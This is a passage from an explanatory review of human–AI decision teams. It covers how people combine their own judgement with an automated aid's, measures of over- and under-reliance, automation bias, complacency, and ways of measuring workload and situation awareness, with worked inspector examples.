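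If the aid's threshold is lowered until it flags 98 of the defective parts and 68 of the sound ones, the aid alone is only 65 percent accurate, but the pair gets about 91 percent right because the inspector throws out most of the extra false alarms. However, the inspector has to look at 166 images instead of 100. If the extra load cut the inspector's accuracy to 80 percent, the pair would get less than 83 percent right, and the original threshold would be better. Sorkin and Woods likewise concluded that designers could make large gains by setting the monitor with the operator's workload in mind.

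*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) applies the argument to machine learning. It considers users who either accept a model's recommendation or solve the task themselves. It proposes training the model to maximize the value of the team's decisions, taking into account the user's skill and how serious mistakes are. This raised the team's expected results on several real datasets. The paper argues more generally that a slightly less accurate model can be worth having if people can predict how it will behave.

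### How people combine their judgement with an aid's

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured how close people using an aid come to the ideal. Participants judged whether blue or orange dots were more common in random-dot images, where the split was only about 52 to 48. After practice, each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that was right 93 percent of the time (a d′ of 3). The aid's answer appeared for one second before the image. Participants knew how accurate the aid was and that they could disagree with it, and they learned after every image whether they had been right.

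The three experiments had 108 people in the final analysis. The aid named a colour in all three, and in the first and third it also gave a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". In the third, participants gained 5 points for each right answer and lost 5 for each wrong one.

Bartlett and McCarley then used people's unaided scores to calculate the d′ predicted by each of seven models of combination. The table's middle columns apply the models to the 70 percent inspector and the 80 percent aid. The last column gives each model's average error in the pooled experiments, where a plus sign means people did worse than the model predicted.

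| Model | How the pair decides | d′, inspector and aid | Accuracy | Predicted minus observed d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Add both impressions, weighted by d′ | 1.98 | 84% | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Add both impressions, weighted equally | 1.93 | 83% | +0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | Shift the person's cutoff by the right amount after each answer from the aid | 1.80 | 82% | +0.69 |
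| No/no | Say "no" only if both say "no" | 1.71 | 75% | +0.46 |
| Best decides | Leave every decision to the better of the two | 1.68 | 80% | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | Take the aid's answer with a probability equal to its accuracy | 1.54 | 78% | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | Settle disagreements at random | 1.35 | 75% | −0.27 |

(The no/no rule has a higher d′ than its accuracy suggests because it leans strongly towards "yes".)

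Average hit and false-alarm rates imply that the aid raised people's accuracy from about 84 percent to about 90 percent, but they would have reached 93 percent by copying the aid every time. Someone with an unaided d′ of 2, about average here, could have reached 95 percent using only the aid's colour answers, and 96 percent using the strength numbers as well.

Probability matching came closest to people's d′ and predicts exactly the 78 percent in the inspector example. But people were probably not matching probabilities, because the model predicts that their readiness to say "orange" would change much more with the aid's answer than it did. None of the other six models predicted those changes well either.

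Two looser models fitted the data about equally well. In one, each person defers to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements. In the other, people move their cutoff in the right direction but not far enough, by 0.54 after one of the aid's answers and 0.60 after the other, when the best shift was about 1.19. Bartlett and McCarley find the second model more plausible, because the first fitted only if people's rates of deferring were spread evenly from never to always. The experiments don't settle which model is right, but a test could check whether people mostly override the aid when they feel sure, as the cutoff model implies, or just as often when they feel unsure.

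Shifting the cutoff too little lowers the pair's accuracy. If the 70 percent inspector moves it by 0.5 instead of 1.32, the pair again gets 78 percent right. The inspector now corrects 10 of the aid's 20 errors, compared with 4 under the best strategy, but also changes 12 of its 80 right answers to wrong ones. Counting only the corrected errors would therefore make this inspector look better than one who used the best strategy.

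The strength numbers seem to have made no difference, since people gained as much from the aid in the second experiment, which left them out. Even a crude rule, such as following the aid when the number was high and overriding it when the number was low, could have helped. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that participants ignored the number to save the effort of reading and remembering it. If so, people could easily ignore a longer explanation too.

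People did worse still on a more realistic task. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022) used the same approach with X-ray images of bags, some containing a knife, and an aid that was also 93 percent reliable. Performance was closest to the coin-flip model's predictions, whether the aid's answer came before or after the image and whether knives were common or rare.

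None of these models covers speed. *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*, by Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett, reports an experiment in which automated support raised people's sensitivity but slowed them down. By a measure based on response times, they worked less efficiently with the support than without it. A person using an aid can therefore be more accurate than the person alone but get less done in the same time.

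### How often pairs beat the better member

To find out how common such shortfalls are, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported scores for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Researchers conventionally call a g of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

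On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, with a 95 percent interval from 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, from −0.39 to −0.07). The 0.64 may be too high, since smaller studies tended to report larger gains over people alone. The pair was still more accurate than its better member in 140 of 315 accuracy results from decision tasks (44 percent), though some of those leads will be luck.

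When people outperformed the AI, the two together tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, they tended to do worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people got 55 percent right, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. On bird photographs, people got 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent.

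If the person's and the AI's errors were independent, the formula for the ideal pair would put the best possible score on the hotel reviews only a fraction of a point above the AI's 73 percent. The people could therefore add almost nothing to the AI's score but could lower it by as much as 18 points. For the birds, the same formula gives about 86 percent, and the pair scored higher. That can happen when an AI fails on images that people find easy. Some participants also saw a description of how accurate the AI was on that type of image, which the formula doesn't account for.

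Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Bartlett and McCarley found that people shifted their cutoffs only slightly, which offers another explanation. People who stay close to their own judgement do only slightly worse than they could when that judgement is better than the AI's, but much worse when the AI's is better.

Clinical data in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) fit this second explanation. In all seven studies, clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. Most of the AI systems were simulated.

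| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Inflammation, endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% |

Clinicians working with the AI did better than either alone in the three studies where clinicians were better than the AI, and in none of the others. The large gain on spinal X-rays is based on only 288 judgements.

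Campagner and colleagues also prove that if the pair keeps every answer on which the person and the AI agree, it beats the AI only when the person's overrides are right more often than wrong, and beats the person only when switches to the AI's answer are. When clinicians assessing colorectal lesions kept their own answer against the AI's, they were right 954 times and wrong 251 times. For bleeding risk, they were right 410 times and wrong 649 times.

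Campagner and colleagues report that in the four studies where the AI was better than the clinicians, the clinicians kept their own answer in 68 to 87 percent of disagreements. When they did, they were wrong more often than right. These counts are evidence against the "dominance trap" the researchers describe, in which a strong AI gradually makes people less willing to correct it.

The same overall pattern appears in studies of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code 420 papers on systems such as chatbots, almost none of which were in the 2024 analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, so most of this research cannot show whether the person added anything.

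### Whether explanations close the gap

In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference. Compared with the better of the person or the aid alone, the average effect was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without. Compared with people alone, it was 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without. The averages with and without explanations come mostly from different experiments, with different tasks and participants, so comparing them is a weaker test than giving people the same aid with and without its explanation. The 2026 analysis linked explanations to larger gains over people alone, but it has the same weakness, and it tested many features of the studies without correcting for the number of tests.

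Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suggest that explanations might fail because participants rarely get feedback. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis had conditions that told participants the right answer after each case, and without this feedback people have little chance of learning when an explanation signals a mistake. When Berger and colleagues re-analysed the data, they found that where people had explanations but no feedback, pairs did clearly worse than the better member (g = −0.31). Where people had both, pairs did better than the better member on average (g = 0.30), but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48 and the estimate is based on only 24 results.

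Without explanations, feedback was not linked to better results. That agrees with Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, where people heard whether they were right after every image and still did worse than the aid. People may need explanations to see how cases differ and feedback to learn which differences matter. But none of the 74 papers gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways that helped.

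## Relying on the aid when it is right and when it is wrong

Suppose inspectors judge 200 images with the aid from the previous section, which is right on 160 of them and wrong on 40. Half the inspectors see only the aid's answer, and the other half also see an explanation of it. Their average scores are:

| Images | Correct without the explanation | Correct with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 160 on which the aid is right | 144 | 152 |
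| 40 on which the aid is wrong | 12 | 4 |
| All 200 | 156 (78%) | 156 (78%) |

The explanation led people to follow the aid more often, whether it was right or wrong, and total accuracy did not change. Each image has only two possible answers, so an inspector who errs when the aid is wrong has given the same answer as the aid. Over-reliance, which means following the aid when it is wrong, rose from 28 images in 40 (70 percent) to 36 in 40 (90 percent). Under-reliance, which means rejecting the aid when it is right, fell from 16 images in 160 (10 percent) to 8 in 160 (5 percent). The 8 extra errors when the aid was wrong offset the 8 extra correct answers when it was right.

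The two effects cancel only because the aid is right on 80 percent of the images. If the aid were right on 90 percent and people followed it at the same rates, they would score 84 percent without the explanation and 86.5 percent with it. If it were right on 70 percent, they would score 72 percent without the explanation and 69.5 percent with it. An experimenter could therefore make the explanation look helpful or harmful by choosing different images.

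Experimenters can avoid this problem by scoring the images the aid got right separately from those it got wrong, but a good aid makes few errors to study. One inspector's score on the 40 images the aid got wrong has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, compared with about 2 for the 160 it got right. An aid that is 95 percent accurate would be wrong on only 10 of 200 images.

### Trust and reliance

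Reliance is a behaviour, so people rely on an aid when they act on its output, whatever they think of it. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that somebody or something will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Beliefs about the automation shape this attitude, the attitude shapes what people intend to do, and circumstances affect whether they do it. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* points out that people may also have to rely on a system they don't trust much.

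Whether people rely on an aid also depends on their confidence in themselves. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days. They could run each of three subsystems by hand or leave it to automation. Their choices depended on how good they thought the automation was compared with themselves, and they rarely changed these choices during a session, even after a failure.

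Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. They call trust that exceeds the automation's abilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They use "resolution" for how closely differences in a person's trust follow differences in ability. Someone who trusts an aid that is right 60 percent of the time almost as much as one that is right 95 percent of the time has poor resolution, even if their average trust is about right.

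Many researchers measure trust with questionnaires, which are easy to give but may not predict behaviour well. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested 17 US Army aviators in a simulator. In each of four trials of about five minutes, the aviators managed four tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation that was 70 or 90 percent reliable. They rated their general readiness to trust automation before the trials and their trust in this system after each one, while the computer logged how long they left the automation on. Aviators who were readier to trust automation in general also trusted this system more, but neither rating predicted how much they used it. They also used the 90 percent automation no more than the 70 percent automation.

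With 17 people, a correlation must reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between people's self-reported reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its advice. A study of 17 people would probably miss a correlation of that size, so Ranes and colleagues' result does not show that trust and reliance are unrelated. But even a correlation of 0.425 accounts for only 18 percent of the variation in behaviour, so a questionnaire is a poor substitute for recording what people do. Time with the automation switched on is also an incomplete measure, because it does not show whether people relied on the automation when it was right.

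### Misuse, disuse and complacency

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named the two ways of relying badly on automation, and researchers still use their terms. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is failing to use it when it would help. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

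In a 2001 report, Dzindolet and colleagues define misuse as relying on an aid when ignoring it would bring better results, and disuse as ignoring an aid when relying on it would bring better results. By that definition, it can be sensible for people to always follow an aid that is far better at the task than they are, even though they will then over-rely on it every time it is wrong. A high rate of over-reliance on individual items therefore does not prove that someone is misusing the aid.

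One explanation for misuse is complacency, a state of mind in which the operator suspects too little. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave the first experimental evidence that it harms performance. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed high or stayed low for some people, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others. Dzindolet and colleagues give these levels as 87.5 and 56.25 percent.

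After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. This happened even when the automation consistently missed nearly half the malfunctions. Singh and colleagues later suggested that the changes in reliability had lowered people's trust and so kept them alert.

But Parasuraman and colleagues measured only how many failures people missed, not what they believed about the automation. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very well whether or not the automation's reliability varied. They may therefore have missed failures because of how they divided their attention between three tasks, rather than because they believed the automation needed no checking. Even so, giving little attention to an automated routine that misses nearly half the malfunctions is a poor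 way to divide it.

### Automation bias

Mosier and Skitka coined the term "automation bias" for using an aid's output as a shortcut instead of actively looking for and weighing information. This can lead to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. It can also lead to commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

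In Skitka's flight simulation, described earlier, the aid raised students' overall score, but they missed about two in five of the events it failed to announce, which students without it almost always caught. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map on the same screen contradicted them. Nearly half followed five or six, and only one person followed none.

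These students estimated that the aid's instructions were right 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. Yet they followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44), while those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the tasks made more (0.66). Skitka's summary reverses the first result, as though students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the variable in the table of correlations is the estimated percentage of wrong instructions.

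Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students, who flew alone or in pairs. Teaching students about omission and commission errors, and how to prevent them, reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 under ordinary instructions. Students told only that they must verify every instruction made 3.31, which was not reliably fewer than 3.84. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages did not help, and neither did a second crew member.

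None of the remedies reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. A wrong instruction gives people something to check, but nothing prompts them to look for a problem when the aid gives no alert. An explanation attached to the aid's output is unlikely to reduce these errors either, because it does not appear when the aid fails to raise an alarm.

### The camouflaged-soldier experiments

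The 2001 report by Dzindolet and colleagues also describes experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base. About half the slides contained a soldier, and each slide appeared for about three quarters of a second. The aid was a "contrast detector" that displayed "present" or "absent".

In one experiment, students saw the detector's answer before giving their own. Its accuracy was 60, 75 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and the students knew the figure. Their error rate, calculated with signal detection methods, was 27 percent on slides where the detector was wrong and 13 percent on slides where it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that students misused the detector more than they disused it.

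An ideal user would also err more often when the aid is wrong, so the two error rates do not establish that. The best strategy for the 70 percent inspector with the 80 percent aid produces errors on 3 percent of the images where the aid is right and 79 percent of those where it is wrong. Stronger evidence of poor reliance is that students did not rely more on the more accurate detectors, although someone with a 90 percent detector should follow it far more readily than someone with a 60 percent detector.

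In other experiments, students gave their own answer and rated their confidence before they saw the detector's answer. After the last slide, they chose whether to be rewarded for their own decisions or the detector's. They earned $0.50 in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision on ten randomly chosen slides. Even among students told that the detector had done far better than they had, 81 percent chose their own decisions.

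Dzindolet and colleagues think the timing explains the difference, because people can use the detector's answer as a shortcut only if they see it before giving their own. But the experiments also measured different things. In one, students could follow or reject the detector on every slide. In the others, they made a single choice about what would determine their reward, and some of their reasons had little to do with accuracy. In one experiment, about one in six students with an automated aid said they felt a moral obligation to rely on themselves.

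The students had high expectations of automation before they used it. They expected the detector to make about 14 errors on 200 slides and another person to make 46. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three further studies with the same kind of slides. Students first thought the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids. Giving them a reason why the aid might err prevented this loss of trust. It increased both their trust and their reliance, even when this was unwarranted.

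This test of an explanation came more than a decade before DARPA's programme. Restoring trust in a good aid is useful because people would otherwise reject too much correct advice, but the same explanation does harm when the aid is poor. A researcher who tested the explanation only with a good aid, or measured only trust, would have concluded that it worked.

An explanation of an aid's errors might make people trust it more because it gives them a reason to excuse those errors. Suppose the experimenter tells users that tree shadows can look like soldiers. Users could then doubt the detector on slides with deep shadows. But they could also blame shadows for every error they have seen, and go back to following the detector on all the slides. Knowing why an aid makes mistakes helps people avoid them only if they can tell which items are affected.

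### Formulas for appropriate reliance

To see whether an aid changes someone's mind, experimenters often record the person's answer before and after the aid's output appears. Of the 22 studies that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed, 20 used this method. But Dzindolet and colleagues argued that answering first may change how people use the aid.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out two simple measures:

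Agreement fraction = final answers that match the aid's ÷ all answers

Switch fraction = answers changed to match the aid's ÷ answers that first differed from the aid's

The agreement fraction includes answers that would have matched the aid's anyway, and the switch fraction leaves them out. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people shift their answer towards the aid's. If someone estimates 40, sees the aid's estimate of 60 and settles on 50, they have moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5.

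None of these measures depends on whether the aid was right. Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. They measure it with two ratios, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = wrong first answers that the person changed to the aid's right answer ÷ all wrong first answers where the aid was right

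RSR = right first answers that the person kept when the aid was wrong ÷ all right first answers where the aid was wrong

To apply them to the 200 images, we need the inspectors' first answers. Suppose the inspectors are 70 percent accurate alone, their errors are independent of the aid's, and they never change an answer that already matches the aid's. Their first answers are then right on 112 of the 160 images where the aid is right, and wrong on 48. On the 40 images where the aid is wrong, their first answers are right on 28 and wrong on 12.

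Without the explanation, they end up with 144 of the 160 right, so they corrected 32 of their 48 errors, and RAIR is 0.67. They keep 12 of the 28 right answers that the aid contradicted, so RSR is 0.43. The table compares all the measures, and its last column shows the best strategy for an inspector who sees only the aid's "yes" or "no".

| Measure | Without the explanation | With the explanation | Best strategy |
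|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78% | 78% | 82% |
| Agreement fraction | 86% | 94% | 93% |
| Switch fraction | 63% | 84% | 82% |
| Over-reliance | 70% | 90% | 79% |
| Under-reliance | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| RAIR | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| RSR | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.30 |

The explanation would look like a large improvement to a researcher who reported only RAIR and a serious failure to one who reported only RSR. RSR also shows the harm more clearly than the over-reliance rate does. On 12 of the 40 images where the aid is wrong, the inspectors make the same mistake before they see its answer. The over-reliance rate includes those 12 images, although the aid changed nothing there, while RSR covers only the 28 on which the aid could mislead them.

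The last column shows that a perfect score is the wrong target. An inspector who uses the best strategy still follows the aid on 79 percent of the images it gets wrong, because the inspector cannot detect most of its errors from the evidence. That inspector's RSR is lower than that of people without the explanation, who keep more of their right answers but also reject much more good advice.

Researchers don't agree on what to call these outcomes. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares three sets of terms. When someone changes a wrong answer to the aid's right one, the traditional term is "appropriate reliance", but Schemmer and colleagues call it "correct AI reliance" and a third group calls it "beneficial over-reliance". Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the pair outperforms both the person alone and the aid alone. Neither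 group of inspectors meets that requirement, since both score 78 percent and the aid alone scores 80.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* covers ten studies that used the traditional approach, ten that used Schemmer and colleagues' approach and two that used the third. Seven studies reported that explanations or other changes to the aid improved appropriate reliance, five reported that they worsened it, and six reported no clear effect. Because the studies defined appropriate reliance so differently, these counts cannot show how often the changes work.

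### Too much reliance or badly placed reliance

A pair can lose accuracy because the person follows the aid too often or too seldom. It can also lose accuracy because the person follows the aid about as often as they should, but on the wrong items. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these losses. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person adopts the aid's answer when it differs from their own, which is what the switch fraction measures. They then compare four scores:

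- R₀ is the baseline, the score from always using the person's answer or always using the aid's, whichever is better.
- R is the benchmark, the best score available from choosing between the two answers item by item, using all the information available.
- Rₘ is the best score somebody could get with the same reliance level as the real person.
- B is the real person's score.

The most the pair can gain over its better member is Δ = R − R₀. Guo and colleagues express both losses as multiples of this gain:

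Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ Δ

Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ Δ

For the 200 images, R₀ is 160, because always following the aid gets 160 right. The benchmark R is about 163.3 when the available information is the inspector's impressions and the aid's answers, so Δ, the difference between R and R₀, is about 3.3. B is 156 both with and without the explanation, about 7 images below R.

The best strategy adopts the aid's answer in 82 percent of disagreements, but inspectors without the explanation do so in only 63 percent. If they still overrode the aid in 37 percent of disagreements, but only on the images where their own impressions were strongest, they would get about 161.5 images right. They therefore lose about 2 images by following the aid too seldom and about 5 by choosing badly when to follow it. Their reliance loss is 0.6 and their discrimination loss is 1.6.

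The explanation led inspectors to adopt the aid's answer in 84 percent of disagreements, which is almost the ideal rate, so their reliance loss was close to zero. But it also made them worse at choosing when to adopt the aid's answer, and their discrimination loss was 2.2.

A designer who saw only the rise in over-reliance from 70 to 90 percent might warn users to trust the aid less. The warning would push their reliance level back towards 63 percent but wouldn't help them recognise the aid's mistakes. Users need information that helps them tell which images the aid is likely to get wrong.

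Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. People followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss.

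The size of the discrimination loss depends on the benchmark, which is hard to estimate when almost every question is different. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues assumed that a rational user could have known the best choice on each observed question. This makes the benchmark too high and exaggerates the loss. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious method that groups similar cases.

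They also argue that explanations would not help a perfectly rational user, who could already work out anything in an explanation derived from the item and the aid's recommendation. Real people miss some of the information in an image or a page of text, so an explanation can help by drawing their attention to it, but it can also draw their attention to the wrong thing.

A recent experiment shows why even a rise in appropriate reliance needs to be split into cases where the aid is right and cases where it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from an AI that combined several kinds of data. Participants saw either a combined recommendation or separate advice from each kind of data, with or without explanations in ordinary language. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with combined advice and by 3.8 points with separate advice.

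But when the advice was wrong, people with explanations correctly overrode it 37.7 percent of the time, compared with 40.0 percent for people without them, a difference that chance could easily produce. The effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the overall improvement is not evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong. If an aid is usually right, making people slightly more willing to follow all its advice can produce the same improvement. The effect on wrong advice is also uncertain, because the margin of error allows for explanations to have lowered correct overrides from 40 percent to roughly 32 percent or raised them to roughly 44 percent.

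## Mental workload and situation awareness

Two people can have the same accuracy, speed and reliance scores but differ in mental workload and situation awareness. Suppose two air traffic controllers each prevent 28 of 30 conflicts between aircraft and take the same amount of time. One is working at full capacity and could not handle a few more aircraft. The other has little to do because automation resolves most of the conflicts, but would need a minute to work out where every aircraft is if the automation stopped.

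The first controller has a high mental workload, meaning that the task demands nearly all their available mental effort. The second has poor situation awareness, or a poor grasp of what is happening in the task, what it means and what is likely to come next. Neither problem affects the scores until the traffic increases or the automation fails, so ergonomists measure workload and situation awareness separately from performance.

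### Measuring workload

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. They rate six aspects of it, usually from 0 to 100. The performance scale runs from perfect to failure, so that a high number always means more load. Here are invented ratings from a controller who has used two aids with equal accuracy and speed:

| Scale | First aid | Second aid |
|---|---|---|
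| Mental demand | 40 | 80 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 10 |
| Temporal demand (time pressure) | 45 | 75 |
| Performance | 30 | 30 |
| Effort | 40 | 80 |
| Frustration | 15 | 25 |
| Average (raw TLX) | 30 | 50 |

In the original version, the person also compares the scales in 15 pairs, each time picking the one that contributed more to the workload. Each scale's weight is the number of times the person picks it. If the controller's weights are 5 for mental demand, 4 for effort, 3 for time pressure, 2 for performance, 1 for frustration and 0 for physical demand, the two aids' scores become 38 and 69. The gap between them grows from 20 points to 31 even though the ratings are the same, so weighted scores from one study can't be compared with raw scores from another.

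A change in one scale may also barely show in the average, since a 12-point fall on one of six scales lowers the average by only 2 points. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people worked with explanations in one of three formats. All three formats reduced mental demand and made people feel they had performed better, but the raw index did not change measurably. Scales can move in opposite directions too. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), extra tasks that raised people's situation awareness took more effort but left them less frustrated.

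People fill in the questionnaire from memory, and each person has their own idea of what a score of 80 means. There is also no agreed score above which an operator is overloaded.

A secondary task measures spare capacity more directly. The experimenter asks the controller to press a pedal whenever a tone sounds, while treating the aircraft as the priority. If the controller responds to 57 of 60 tones with the first aid and 42 of 60 with the second, the second aid probably leaves less spare attention. The comparison works only if the controller handles the aircraft equally well both times, since people can catch more tones by neglecting the aircraft. Responding to the tones also adds to the workload being measured, and a listening task may miss workload that is mainly visual.

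Some experimenters make the secondary task less artificial by choosing one that belongs to the job. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. While diagnosing and repairing faults, they also had to record the carbon dioxide level every 60 seconds.

### Measuring situation awareness

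The best-known test of situation awareness is the situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT), developed by the engineer Mica Endsley. The experimenter stops the simulation at a moment the participant can't predict, blanks the screens and asks questions, then scores the answers against the simulator's record. The questions cover Endsley's three levels of awareness:

- **Perception:** At what altitude is this aircraft flying?
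- **Comprehension:** Which aircraft are at the same altitude on converging paths?
- **Projection:** Which of them will come too close if nobody acts?

A controller who answers the first question correctly but not the third has seen the information but not worked out what will happen next. A single total score would not show this difference, so researchers often report the levels separately.

SAGAT partly tests memory. A controller who never memorises altitudes, because they are always on the screen, will fail a question about them yet may work well. The questions also teach participants what to watch for, and stopping the task may disrupt it. The method needs a simulator because researchers cannot pause real traffic. Six stops with five questions each produce only 30 answers, so a controller's score of 70 percent has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, even if the answers are independent.

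*Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) lists two alternatives. In the situation present assessment method (SPAM), the screens stay visible and the experimenter times the answers, on the theory that someone with good awareness knows the answer or where to find it. But a slow answer may only mean that the person was busy. The situation awareness rating technique (SART) asks people to rate their own awareness. It is quick and works outside a simulator, but a controller who has forgotten an aircraft won't know to give a lower rating.

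### What more automation costs

Ergonomists call people "out of the loop" when automation does so much of a task that they lose track of it. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes laboratory work by Wickens and Kessel in which operators removed from control reacted more slowly and less accurately.

Automation can take over more or less of a task. It may gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out. The degree of automation rises as the machine takes over later stages, or more of the work within a stage. In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees. For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if every step up in automation raised the score in question, −1 if every step lowered it, and 0 if there was no overall tendency. They then averaged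 the taus:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 | 0.11 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |

(Here p is the probability of getting an average at least this far in the predicted direction by chance. The published figure for workload is 0.056, but the published test statistic, t = −1.28, corresponds to about 0.11 with 12 experiments.)

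More automation tended to improve routine work but worsen recovery when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the tallest trees fall hardest. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that the harm was most likely once automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions.

Only the benefit to routine performance is well supported. A test that allowed for effects in either direction would double the other p values, to about 0.06 for performance after failure and 0.10 for situation awareness. Tau also depends only on the order of the conditions, so it does not show how much worse people became. More broadly, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones.

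Experiments differ in the degree of automation at which problems appear. Manzey and colleagues gave some of their 56 students no aid and the others one of three automated aids. The first diagnosed faults, the second also recommended repairs, and the third also carried out the repairs once the student confirmed them. Automation improved performance on the main and secondary tasks and lowered workload ratings. Students had trouble returning to manual work only after using the third aid, but complacency and automation bias appeared with all three.

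Manzey and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Lorenz and others with the opposite result. People recovered better from a complete failure after using an aid that acted unless they vetoed it. They had spent more time checking its diagnoses, possibly because they had a fixed interval in which to object. The experiment had strong practice effects, so the cause is uncertain, but how people use the time automation frees up seems to matter. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) likewise found that drivers' situation awareness is worse than in manual driving when they use the automation to do something else.

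Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested how the degree of automation affects people's performance when the automation misses a conflict. They used an air traffic simulation with 204 students. For half, the automation resolved conflicts by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. For the others, it only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, including pairs that would narrowly miss each other, and the student decided whether to act. Both versions missed the same six of 30 conflicts, and students who had only the highlighting resolved these six faster.

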